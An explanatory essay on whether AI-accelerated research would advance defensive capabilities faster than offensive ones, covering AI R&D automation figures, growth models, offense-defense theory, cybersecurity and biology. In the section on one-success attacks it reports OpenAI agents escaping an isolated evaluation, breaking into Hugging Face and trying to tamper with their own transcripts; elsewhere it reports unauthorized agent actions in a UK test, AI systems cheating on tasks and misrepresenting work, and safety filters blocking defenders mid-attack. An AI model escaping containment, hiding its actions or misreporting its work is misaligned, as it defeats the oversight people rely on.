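# Whether AI-accelerated research would advance defensive capabilities faster than offensive ones

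## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of research. They write and run code, analyze data, draft papers and, at the companies that build them, help develop their successors. AI-accelerated research is research and development, in any field, that goes faster because AI systems do a large part of the work. It could make both weapons and defenses, such as vaccines, software fixes and early-warning systems, available years sooner.

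Researchers disagree about whether offense or defense would gain more from AI-accelerated research. Some expect defense to gain more, mainly because defenders have more money and more people to use new tools. Others expect offense to gain more, because an attacker can use a discovery immediately while a defender still has to test a remedy and install it everywhere. Still others think speed alone favors neither side.

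Offensive capability is the ability to harm others against their will, and it includes weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. Defensive capability is the ability to prevent, detect, withstand or recover from such harm. AI can add to either. Evaluators use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI help than without it.

### Automating AI research and automating the rest

Automating AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI models, is different from automating research in other fields, such as immunology, materials or radar. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers to frontier AI, because only thousands of people work on it today and AI systems can run as many copies in parallel. This would produce better models, which would then be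 used in science and industry at large. The gains would not carry over automatically, because a model that excels at improving training code would still be held up by physical steps such as growing a cell culture.

Automation has gone furthest in AI research, at least by the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI relies on both reports, though Anthropic acknowledged that the 26 percent figure came from ratings by its own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much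 code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Better evidence came on November 5, 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that an index of the company's scores on standard tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as the cause. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Diario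 Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reported, and gave a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average, but the company's progress only doubled. Part of the gap may be overestimation, since the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Part of it is probably because a laboratory's progress depends on training runs, computing power and good choices about what to try, as well as on how quickly staff finish their own tasks.

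There are also good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much." According to Diario Popular's summary, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), "AI is speeding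 up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company reaches when AI-driven research produces two years of progress, measured at the baseline rate, in one year. In August Anthropic said it was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic does not think its newest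 released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to being able to substitute for its research staff.

None of this establishes that the acceleration sustains itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this would require every doubling of research effort to yield at least a doubling of performance, over many doublings. If returns are lower, one generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, the next might add only half, and the burst would fade. A single very good tool would also speed up a laboratory's progress, which would then continue at the new rate. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would have to show the rate continuing to rise as each new model joins the work, and one year of data from one company is too little for that.

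There are hints in that direction. METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, although people still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. The published evidence doesn't settle whether it does compound.

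For other fields, the evidence is more about how much researchers use AI than how much it speeds up their work. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the study in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026). Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 percent of the research sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Laboratory and clinical work has so far changed least. Researchers in medicine and the laboratory-based physical sciences used Claude relatively little, and data collection, which takes 28.6 percent of researchers' working time, made up only 11.5 percent of their Claude sessions. Writing's share of sessions was twice its share of working time.

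### How a century of progress might fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI would probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as would take a hundred years at the last century's average pace. They base this mainly on a comparison of growth rates.

The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase the number of AI "researchers" the world can run 25-fold a year, or by 2,400 percent. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so AI effort grows 600 times as fast. This difference has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of the research. Once AI effort equals the human total, which the two authors think fairly likely within a decade or two, total effort starts to grow at close to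 the AI rate.

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, and the argument allows for this with a simple growth model. In its usual form the model is

g = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

where g is the rate of technological progress, S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and c is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 means that researchers who work in parallel duplicate and obstruct each other ("stepping on toes"). A positive β means that each advance makes the next one harder to find ("fishing out"). With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, which is close to a doubling every year. For comparison, growth of 4 percent a year would multiply human effort about fiftyfold over a full century. The accelerated decade has to reach the same result in a tenth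 of the time.

They then compare this requirement with what AI could supply. Their conservative scenario assumes that AI reaches parity only when training runs can grow no further, that no feedback loop appears, and that the remaining trends slow by about 30 percent. AI research effort would still grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. By their model, that growth would produce more than three hundred years of progress. The estimate therefore does not depend on self-sustaining acceleration, which they consider about as likely as not.

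Research also depends on experiments, which need equipment and physical labor, and some, such as human drug trials, take time that cannot be shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant reasoning would partly make up for this by designing far better experiments, reusing old data and replacing some physical tests with simulation. They then raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to cover what remains. The conservative scenario exceeds even that by a factor of a thousand, but the 10,000-fold figure is assumed rather than measured. The estimate is weakest here, because if ten times more thought cannot make up for a missing laboratory, a million times more may not either.

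The projected century of progress in a decade is also an average over all technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could happen with no progress at all in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. They expect the results to include new weapons as well as cures. For the contest between offense and defense, the distribution of progress across fields matters more than the total, because a decade that transformed software but not clinical medicine would help some attackers and some defenders far more than others. Human decisions would not speed up much in any case. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

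### The offense-defense balance

The standard concept for comparing offense and defense, the offense-defense balance, comes from the study of war. Robert Jervis introduced it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain when states have reason to fear each other. In his account, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. States then benefit from striking first, and even peaceful states arm. To make the balance measurable, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998) as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent 100 million dollars and the attacker needs 300 million to break through, the ratio is 3. A new technology that lowers the ratio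 to 2 shifts the balance toward offense, even though attacking still costs more than defending.

Outside territorial war, the balance is between what an attacker must spend to succeed and what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Even this is hard to measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Scholars have also used the term, he notes, for the damage done, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He thinks a single definition isn't feasible and may not be desirable, and some critics doubt the concept itself. Lohn advises asking which way a technology moves the balance, whatever its starting point.

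The original theory also assumed two states facing each other. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat society as a whole as the party at risk, because the effects of releasing an AI model extend beyond a single rival. They also observe that the same AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another.

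### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that defense would advance faster can mean that protection arrives earlier than it otherwise would, or earlier than the weapon. It can also mean that the offense-defense balance shifts toward the defender, or that people suffer less harm. These outcomes are easy to confuse because in ordinary times they tend to occur together.

A vaccine that has been designed but not yet manufactured doesn't protect anyone, because it hasn't been deployed. Deployment covers everything between a finished design and protection in use, including testing, approval, manufacture and installation. The exposure window is the time between when an attack becomes possible and when a defense against it is in place. As an invented example, research might become ten times as fast for both sides while deployment of the vaccine still takes two years.

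| | Research at today's speed | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design finished | Year 10 | Year 1 |
| Attack becomes possible | Year 11 | Year 1.1 |
| Vaccine in use | Year 12 | Year 3 |
| Exposure window | 1 year | 1.9 years |

The exposure window has almost doubled, because the wait for the attack has shrunk while the doses take no less time to arrive. This happened even though defense has done very well judged by dates, with the design coming nine years sooner and still preceding the attack.

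Relative capability is harder to judge from the table. Once the defender has the vaccine design, it only has to pay for doses, which improves its side of the cost ratio. But the attacker's research has also become cheaper, and the dates don't show whose costs fell more. A cost ratio also leaves out time. In year 2, the defender may have plenty of money for vaccination but no vaccine to buy.

During the exposure window, people would be as vulnerable to a deliberate attack as if the vaccine had not been designed. But the vaccine comes into use nine years sooner, and during those years it would also prevent natural outbreaks of the same disease. Whether total harm goes up or down therefore depends not only on the dates but also on how likely an attack is, how common natural outbreaks are and how severe each would be.

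### From shared discoveries to protective technology

Defensive and offensive projects often overlap, although the example treated the vaccine and the attack as separate. Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they serve both protection and harm. Corsi and colleagues regard advanced AI as dual-use by nature, with some exceptions. How much the two uses overlap varies greatly between technologies.

In software, offensive and defensive research can overlap completely. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and finding one takes the same work whatever the finder intends. The defender then writes a repair and persuades users to install it, while the attacker uses the flaw to break in. AI that finds flaws faster helps both equally up to discovery. After that, the advantage depends on who found the flaw first and how quickly the repair reaches the machines that need it. If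 attackers are already using a vulnerability when it becomes publicly known, it is called a zero-day, and the defender starts late.

Protein design is different because attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge but need different products. Proteins are the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million of them. Corsi and colleagues list both new treatments and harmful biological agents among the possible uses of such a system. Faster research on the shared knowledge brings both closer. Each side must then do further work of its own, which for a medicine includes clinical trials and approval that an attacker doesn't need.

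Air filtration is almost purely protective. A filter that removes particles from indoor air works against natural viruses, deliberately released ones and wildfire smoke, and is of very little use for hurting anyone. But it can make a government more willing to use a weapon that spreads through the air, because a government whose own population breathes filtered air has less to fear from such a weapon.

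This matters for differential technology development, the policy of deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of harmful ones. A funder can pay for more research on air filtration and give attackers almost nothing. Choosing the topic does not help with software flaws, because the same discovery is useful for both defense and offense. Defenders then need a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers lack. It lasts only until diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to everyone else, gives attackers the same tools.

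## The view that defense would gain more

The best-known recent argument for putting protective technology first is *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with one side of the AI debate that technology is so beneficial that delaying it does great harm, and with the other that AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies and deserves unusual care. He concludes that people should keep developing technology quickly but prioritize the kinds that protect them, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

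The "d" also stands for decentralization. Buterin is wary of giving a central authority control of a dangerous technology, and people can often use protective technology without one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on global problems, he argued that seafaring island powers tended to value freedom, openness and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. If he is right, a world where defense is easy would be better governed as well as safer.

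An essay on the blog The Course Correct sets out the case for defensive acceleration before criticizing it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing an early version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They can't do this when the first accident could be catastrophic, and they can't forecast new technologies well either. Defenses help with both problems because they protect people without anyone having to predict or police every misuse. If everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments, causing a pandemic on purpose would be much harder, and fewer people might try.

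Defensive acceleration is a proposal about what to develop, so it does not by itself predict that defense will win. Alongside defensive technology, *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) proposes legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI. It also proposes a "soft pause" as a fallback, a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). The inclusion of a fallback suggests that Buterin is not certain defense would win.

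The prediction that defense would gain more depends on four premises: lawful actors have most of the resources, they control what they protect, they can get new AI systems first, and some protections stop whole classes of attack. Most of the detailed arguments for these premises concern software.

### Money, computing power and people

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that there are "far more defenders than attackers and we have far more GPUs". GPUs are the chips that run AI models, so whoever has the most can run the most AI researchers. Saxe adds that defenders have a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly, since a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organization it wants.

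That last point also counts against the premise. Defenders had more people and money before AI, and in Saxe's view they are losing. Lawful organizations spend most of their money on things other than protection. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in cyber defense in August 2026. In their open letter (OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*), the companies admit that security teams have been "historically under-resourced", particularly those that protect critical infrastructure.

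The problem is harder for small countries. Estonia has defended itself against a much larger adversary since 2007, when it suffered the first cyberattack on a national scale. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), a group of Estonian officials, bankers and academics, argue in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* that most nations are now "the smaller force" against the volume of attacks they face. They consider it unsustainable to match attackers' spending, because a defender's effort grows linearly while AI makes attacks cheaper and more numerous. They recommend making each unit of defense more effective and accepting that some attacks will succeed without doing decisive damage.

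Advocates can reply that defenders have lacked skilled labor more than money, and that AI lets them buy that labor. An AI tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its own kernel search and prepared patches for 948 potential issues, which works out to about $1,300 per issue. Each repair can protect every organization that installs it, so a few rich defenders can do much of the repair work for poorer ones.

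OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for essential services and organizations with few resources. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) notes that the company is offering access to its tools rather than money. Attackers also benefit when searching for flaws costs less, so greater resources favor defense only if lawful organizations use them to find and repair flaws.

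### Control over the systems under attack

Attackers have to deal with a system as they find it, while its owner can inspect, change or replace it. Saxe makes this point about software, which defenders can check with AI before they release it.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because they can impose "delays and frictions". In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gives examples of such measures: isolating networks from each other, giving each account only the access it needs, and layering independent controls so that several must fail before anything catastrophic happens. These barriers make AI's speed less useful to an attacker. An AI system may try thousands of ideas in the time a human intruder tries one, but it still has to get through each barrier, and every failed attempt gives the defender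 a chance to notice.

The CSET argument holds only if AI reliably performs the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and attack tactics. CSET says the resulting advantage is "far from guaranteed" and describes several ways defenders could lose it. AI components are often vulnerable themselves. They can also concentrate too much information or control in one target, and an organization that removes its manual controls has less to fall back on during an attack. CSET does not think there is a single answer to whether AI will make cyber offense or defense dominant, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

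Many owners can't easily change their systems. The US government spends at least $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it to operate and maintain existing systems, according to WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026). The tax authority still keeps individual taxpayers' records in a system from 1970, written in a programming language that schools have not taught for decades.

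Even in open-source software, repairs fall behind discoveries. Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects on October 25, 2026, according to Exame. The project had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466 of them. Not every finding is a serious flaw, and an accepted patch protects only the users who install it.

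Advocates expect AI to take over the repairs as well. Brockman asked an OpenAI system to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then took an hour to fix them and move the site to a different hosting service. His site was simple and had one owner, whereas larger systems need more care because a repair can break something that used to work. Trail of Bits found 21 such regressions in more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted, though it reported that none weakened a security protection. Control over their own systems is therefore an advantage for defenders when those systems are small and modern, but there is much less evidence that AI can quickly repair old ones, such as a tax system from 1970.

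### Early access and the "defender's window"

The companies that build the most capable AI systems can give defenders a head start by letting them use those systems first. OpenAI calls this the "defender's window". *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint for governments, claims that the window is open now and gives defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". It asks governments to require AI developers, the services that host models, and their users to secure their systems. It also asks governments to help modernize cyber defenses and address old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

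Anthropic made a similar argument in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos model to selected companies and open-source developers. In a passage quoted in *Has AI's 'ring of power' now appeared?*, the company wrote that "most security tooling has historically benefitted defenders more than attackers" and that it expected the same of AI "eventually". It warned that the transition might be "tumultuous". The hope is that defenders will repair the most important systems before comparable models become widely available, and that the repaired software will stay safer. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* accepts that this outcome is possible but doubts that anyone knows what will break during the transition.

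OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used its early access to OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and that all four now have published fixes.

The lead may be short, however. Brockman and Saxe both estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI models capable of serious cyberattacks were "months away" from being widely available.

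Attackers may not need to catch up. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said even "capable mid-tier systems" give attackers a meaningful advantage. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords.

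Defenders also can't assume that they alone know about a flaw. OpenAI's project found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, but the security company Wiz independently found and reported the same ones. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the five-stage process that OpenAI proposed afterwards. A small group first confirms the flaw and tests a fix. The organizations best placed to protect others hear about it next, then governments, then more software distributors and operators, and finally the public. Each stage gives more defenders time to prepare but also makes a leak more likely.

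Those who expect a window in which defenders lead reply that even a short lead can do lasting good, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get better tools. They can also cite a finding by Google's threat-intelligence team, reported by Times Leader, that monthly vulnerability disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 but attackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because investigators can count only the attacks they detect, and a single flaw in widely used software can do more damage than thousands of flaws in obscure software.

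The companies that say defenders have a limited window to act also sell the systems they say defenders need. Brockman's advice to other organizations includes adopting OpenAI's coding agent and applying for its restricted cyber program, and a warning that time is short encourages them to buy soon. But he also says that competitors offer alternatives and that getting a capable tool to defenders matters more than which tool it is.

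Support also comes from institutions that don't sell AI models, including CSET and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Experts they consulted concluded that AI could eventually shift the advantage to defenders, given enough investment and the right incentives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. But these experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, whereas OpenAI says that defenders have the advantage now. Their near-term forecast makes the "defender's window" harder to accept at face value.

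Those who expect defense to gain more also disagree about who should have access to the best models. Saxe wants them to be widely available, with monitoring, because he thinks restrictions mostly hold back defenders. For example, while OpenCode, which makes a programming tool, was under attack in October 2026, the AI models it was using to defend itself began refusing requests because of their safety filters, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. The company got access to a less restricted program during the attack, but only because it had applied beforehand.

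### Protection against whole classes of attack

Some protections stop many attacks at once by removing a weakness those attacks share. If defenders had to answer every attack separately, faster research could simply give both sides more work. Brockman says OpenAI is training models to write highly secure code, with the goal of eliminating some classes of vulnerability in new software. He also expects AI to make formal verification practical, which would let developers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Unlike testing, which checks only selected inputs, a proof covers every input the description allows, including ones no attacker has tried. People have found such proofs too laborious for most software, but AI models are becoming very good at mathematics.

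A proof covers only what its description covers, though. It may show that a login system accepts only the correct password, but not whether the person typing the password stole it. Even when new code is secure, old code stays in place until somebody replaces it. Defenders can combine protections. A second login check, for example, works against many kinds of password theft, including some that nobody has invented yet. Organizations have had this option for years, but the devices in the February attack reportedly lacked it.

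The premise is harder to apply outside software. The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" and calling it only "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance toward defense. Broad protections such as air filtration exist, but people have to install them building by building.

The Course Correct adds that rival states may each be both attacker and defender. Like air filtration, other defenses could embolden an attacker, and the essay cites anti-ballistic missiles as a defensive technology that can be destabilizing. It considers defensive acceleration more promising when it is clear who the attacker is, as with a lone terrorist who wants to spread a disease. It still favors "careful defensive steering" but rejects the idea that innovation alone can bring safety.

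### What would have to be true

For software, this view is right only if lawful organizations use their larger resources to get fixes installed. Hospitals, water utilities and small governments would need skilled help as well as access to an AI model. Maintainers would have to test and accept fixes about as fast as AI finds flaws, and owners would have to replace the systems they can't fix.

The head start would also have to last longer than it takes to fix flaws. Times Leader reports that many organizations need 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw, which fits within a lead of a few months. But it also cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. A longer lead would help with the rest only if companies used the time to fix them. Protections against whole classes of attack would have to reach old systems as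 well as new ones, and the AI that defenders install would have to remove more weaknesses than it adds.

If all this happened, software could end up more secure than it is today, even after a period in which attackers did more damage. Both Anthropic and the National Academies' experts allow for such a period, which is compatible with the claim that defense gains more in the long run.

A general advantage for defense would require similar conditions in other fields. In biology, protection would have to reach people before an attack did. Between states, new defenses would have to make attacks less attractive without making the states that have them more willing to attack.

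## The view that offense would gain more

Defenders could have more money, more computing power and better AI models than attackers and still lose ground. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, gave one reason in a CNN interview, reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy*. People often say the defending side may have more resources, he said, but an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to win every time. Hinton expects many dangerous cyberattacks, though he stressed that the future is very uncertain.

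Another argument for this view is that attackers can ignore laws and safety tests, and can often make do with a product that works badly. Some harms also spread without further effort from whoever started them. And as AI reduces the resources needed for design work, more people may be able to attempt what only states could do before. If these arguments are right, attackers would gain more even if AI sped up both sides' research equally.

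### When one success is enough

Hinton's asymmetry is clearest when an attacker has many possible ways in. A large company has thousands of computers, accounts and suppliers. An intruder needs to find only one weak point among them, and AI makes it easier to check them all.

After getting in, however, an intruder usually has to take several more steps before doing serious damage. The asymmetry then reverses, because the attacker has to succeed at every step, while the defender only has to catch one.

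Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of evading detection at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of evading detection at all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A defender with only a 10 percent chance of detecting each step would therefore still catch about two attacks out of three.

But the attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

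| Chance of evading detection at each step | Chance that one ten-step attack succeeds | Chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 43% |
| 90% | 35% | 88% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |

Small changes in an attacker's chance of success at each step compound over the whole attack. If AI monitoring lowers that chance from 90 to 80 percent, a single attack becomes less than a third as likely to succeed. If AI instead helps the attacker hide and raises the chance from 90 to 95 percent, the attack succeeds more often than not.

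The last column assumes that when an attempt fails, the attacker loses nothing and the defender learns nothing. That is wrong for a spy who goes to prison or a group that loses a year's preparation, but closer to the truth for someone running cheap AI agents from a country that won't prosecute.

The calculation can also overstate the defender's advantage. If the same blind spot hides all ten steps, the steps aren't independent, and the attack may succeed 90 percent of the time instead of 35. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it before the last step. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cyber evaluation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, according to GovAI. Nobody stopped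 this multi-step attack in time. Rzeczpospolita notes that OpenAI had switched off the standard safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence of what AI agents can do than of how ordinary products behave.

How much one successful attack matters depends on whether the victim can recover. A company that finds an intruder can usually shut the intruder out, restore its files from backups and repair the flaw. The Estonian group's advice to accept some successful attacks rests on this kind of recovery. But nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release. The defender can still catch the attacker before then, but detection afterward only allows the response to begin. Against irreversible harm, the defender therefore has to stop every attempt for as long as anyone keeps trying, and Hinton's premise holds in full.

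### Rules, errors and side effects

An attacker can skip the trials and approval that a new medicine needs, and may even want to harm bystanders. Defenses also usually have to be more precise than attacks. The regressions that Trail of Bits found are a problem for defenders, but an attacker whose program fails on 99 computers out of 100 still gets into one.

While AI remains unreliable, its mistakes are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. GovAI notes that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and can't complete some tasks at all. An attacker can discard the failures and use whatever works. A hospital that lets an unreliable system rewrite its software is taking a much bigger risk, so it has to spend time checking the changes.

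Only some attackers have these advantages. A terrorist group may not care whom it kills, but an army wants weapons that work when needed and spare its own troops. A criminal who locks a company's files needs the victim to believe that paying will restore them. Attackers who break the law also have to hide their purchases and recruit in secret, and they usually can't test a weapon at full scale without giving themselves away. Defenders can hire openly, share results and run trials with thousands of volunteers.

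### Harm that spreads by itself

A virus copies itself and spreads from person to person with no further work by whoever released it. A vaccine doesn't spread this way, so somebody has to produce every dose and give it to a person. Some malicious software also copies itself from one machine to the next.

Growth of this kind makes delay dangerous. If an outbreak doubles every five days, a defender who responds thirty days late faces 64 times as many infected people, with the same number of clinics and nurses.

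The same arithmetic makes speed more valuable to the defender. If AI-accelerated research brought detection or treatment forward by a month, the response would begin with one sixty-fourth as many infections. Some protections also spread with little effort. A software company can send a fix to millions of customers with automatic updates, though many hospitals and factories turn these off because an unexpected change could stop their equipment. The premise is strongest for contagious disease, where protection has to reach people physically, and weaker for software that its maker can update remotely.

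### More people able to attack

So far, almost no one but states has been able to build the most destructive weapons, because the work took large teams of experts. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the first part of a series on offensive AI, argues that human-level AI assistance could be enough for non-state actors to acquire weapons of mass destruction, especially biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also argues that more specialized systems, superhuman at biological or robotics engineering, could contribute to cheap "superweapons" such as swarms of autonomous drones.

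A larger number of capable actors raises the risk even if none of them is especially dangerous. Suppose ten organizations could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 1 percent. With 1,000 such organizations it is 63 percent.

The example probably exaggerates the effect, since newcomers would tend to be less competent than the states that came first. But the newcomers may be harder to deter. A government considering a nuclear attack has to expect retaliation against its own cities, while a small group may have no territory to lose, and some of its members may be willing to die.

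Some attacks may happen without any person intending them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a test 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet, according to Rzeczpospolita. Of the 19 actions the institute recorded, 17 came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rate is therefore weak evidence about AI models in general, but the results show that there could be more attackers than people with a motive to attack.

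AI-accelerated research makes expert knowledge easier to obtain, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to turn a design into a weapon. The argument that offense would gain more is strongest when the weapon is software, because designing it is most of the effort. When someone has to make and deliver a physical object, easier design removes only one of several obstacles.

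### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry about widely available weapons its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. People keep inventing new technologies, and they can't uninvent them.

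Bostrom's example of luck is nuclear weapons. They need special materials that are very hard to produce, so only a few states have them. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials. Before they did the research, physicists didn't know that the weapons would be hard to make.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable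 way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom also considers dangers other than easily made weapons. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, or lead millions of people to each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. It might also cause a catastrophe by accident, because nobody foresaw what an experiment would do.

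AI-accelerated research would produce inventions faster, including any catastrophic technology that humanity would have invented anyway. This alone does not favor offense, because protective inventions would also come sooner. The danger is that police forces, courts and treaties would not develop any faster, so humanity would face the catastrophic technology with weaker institutions than it would otherwise have had.

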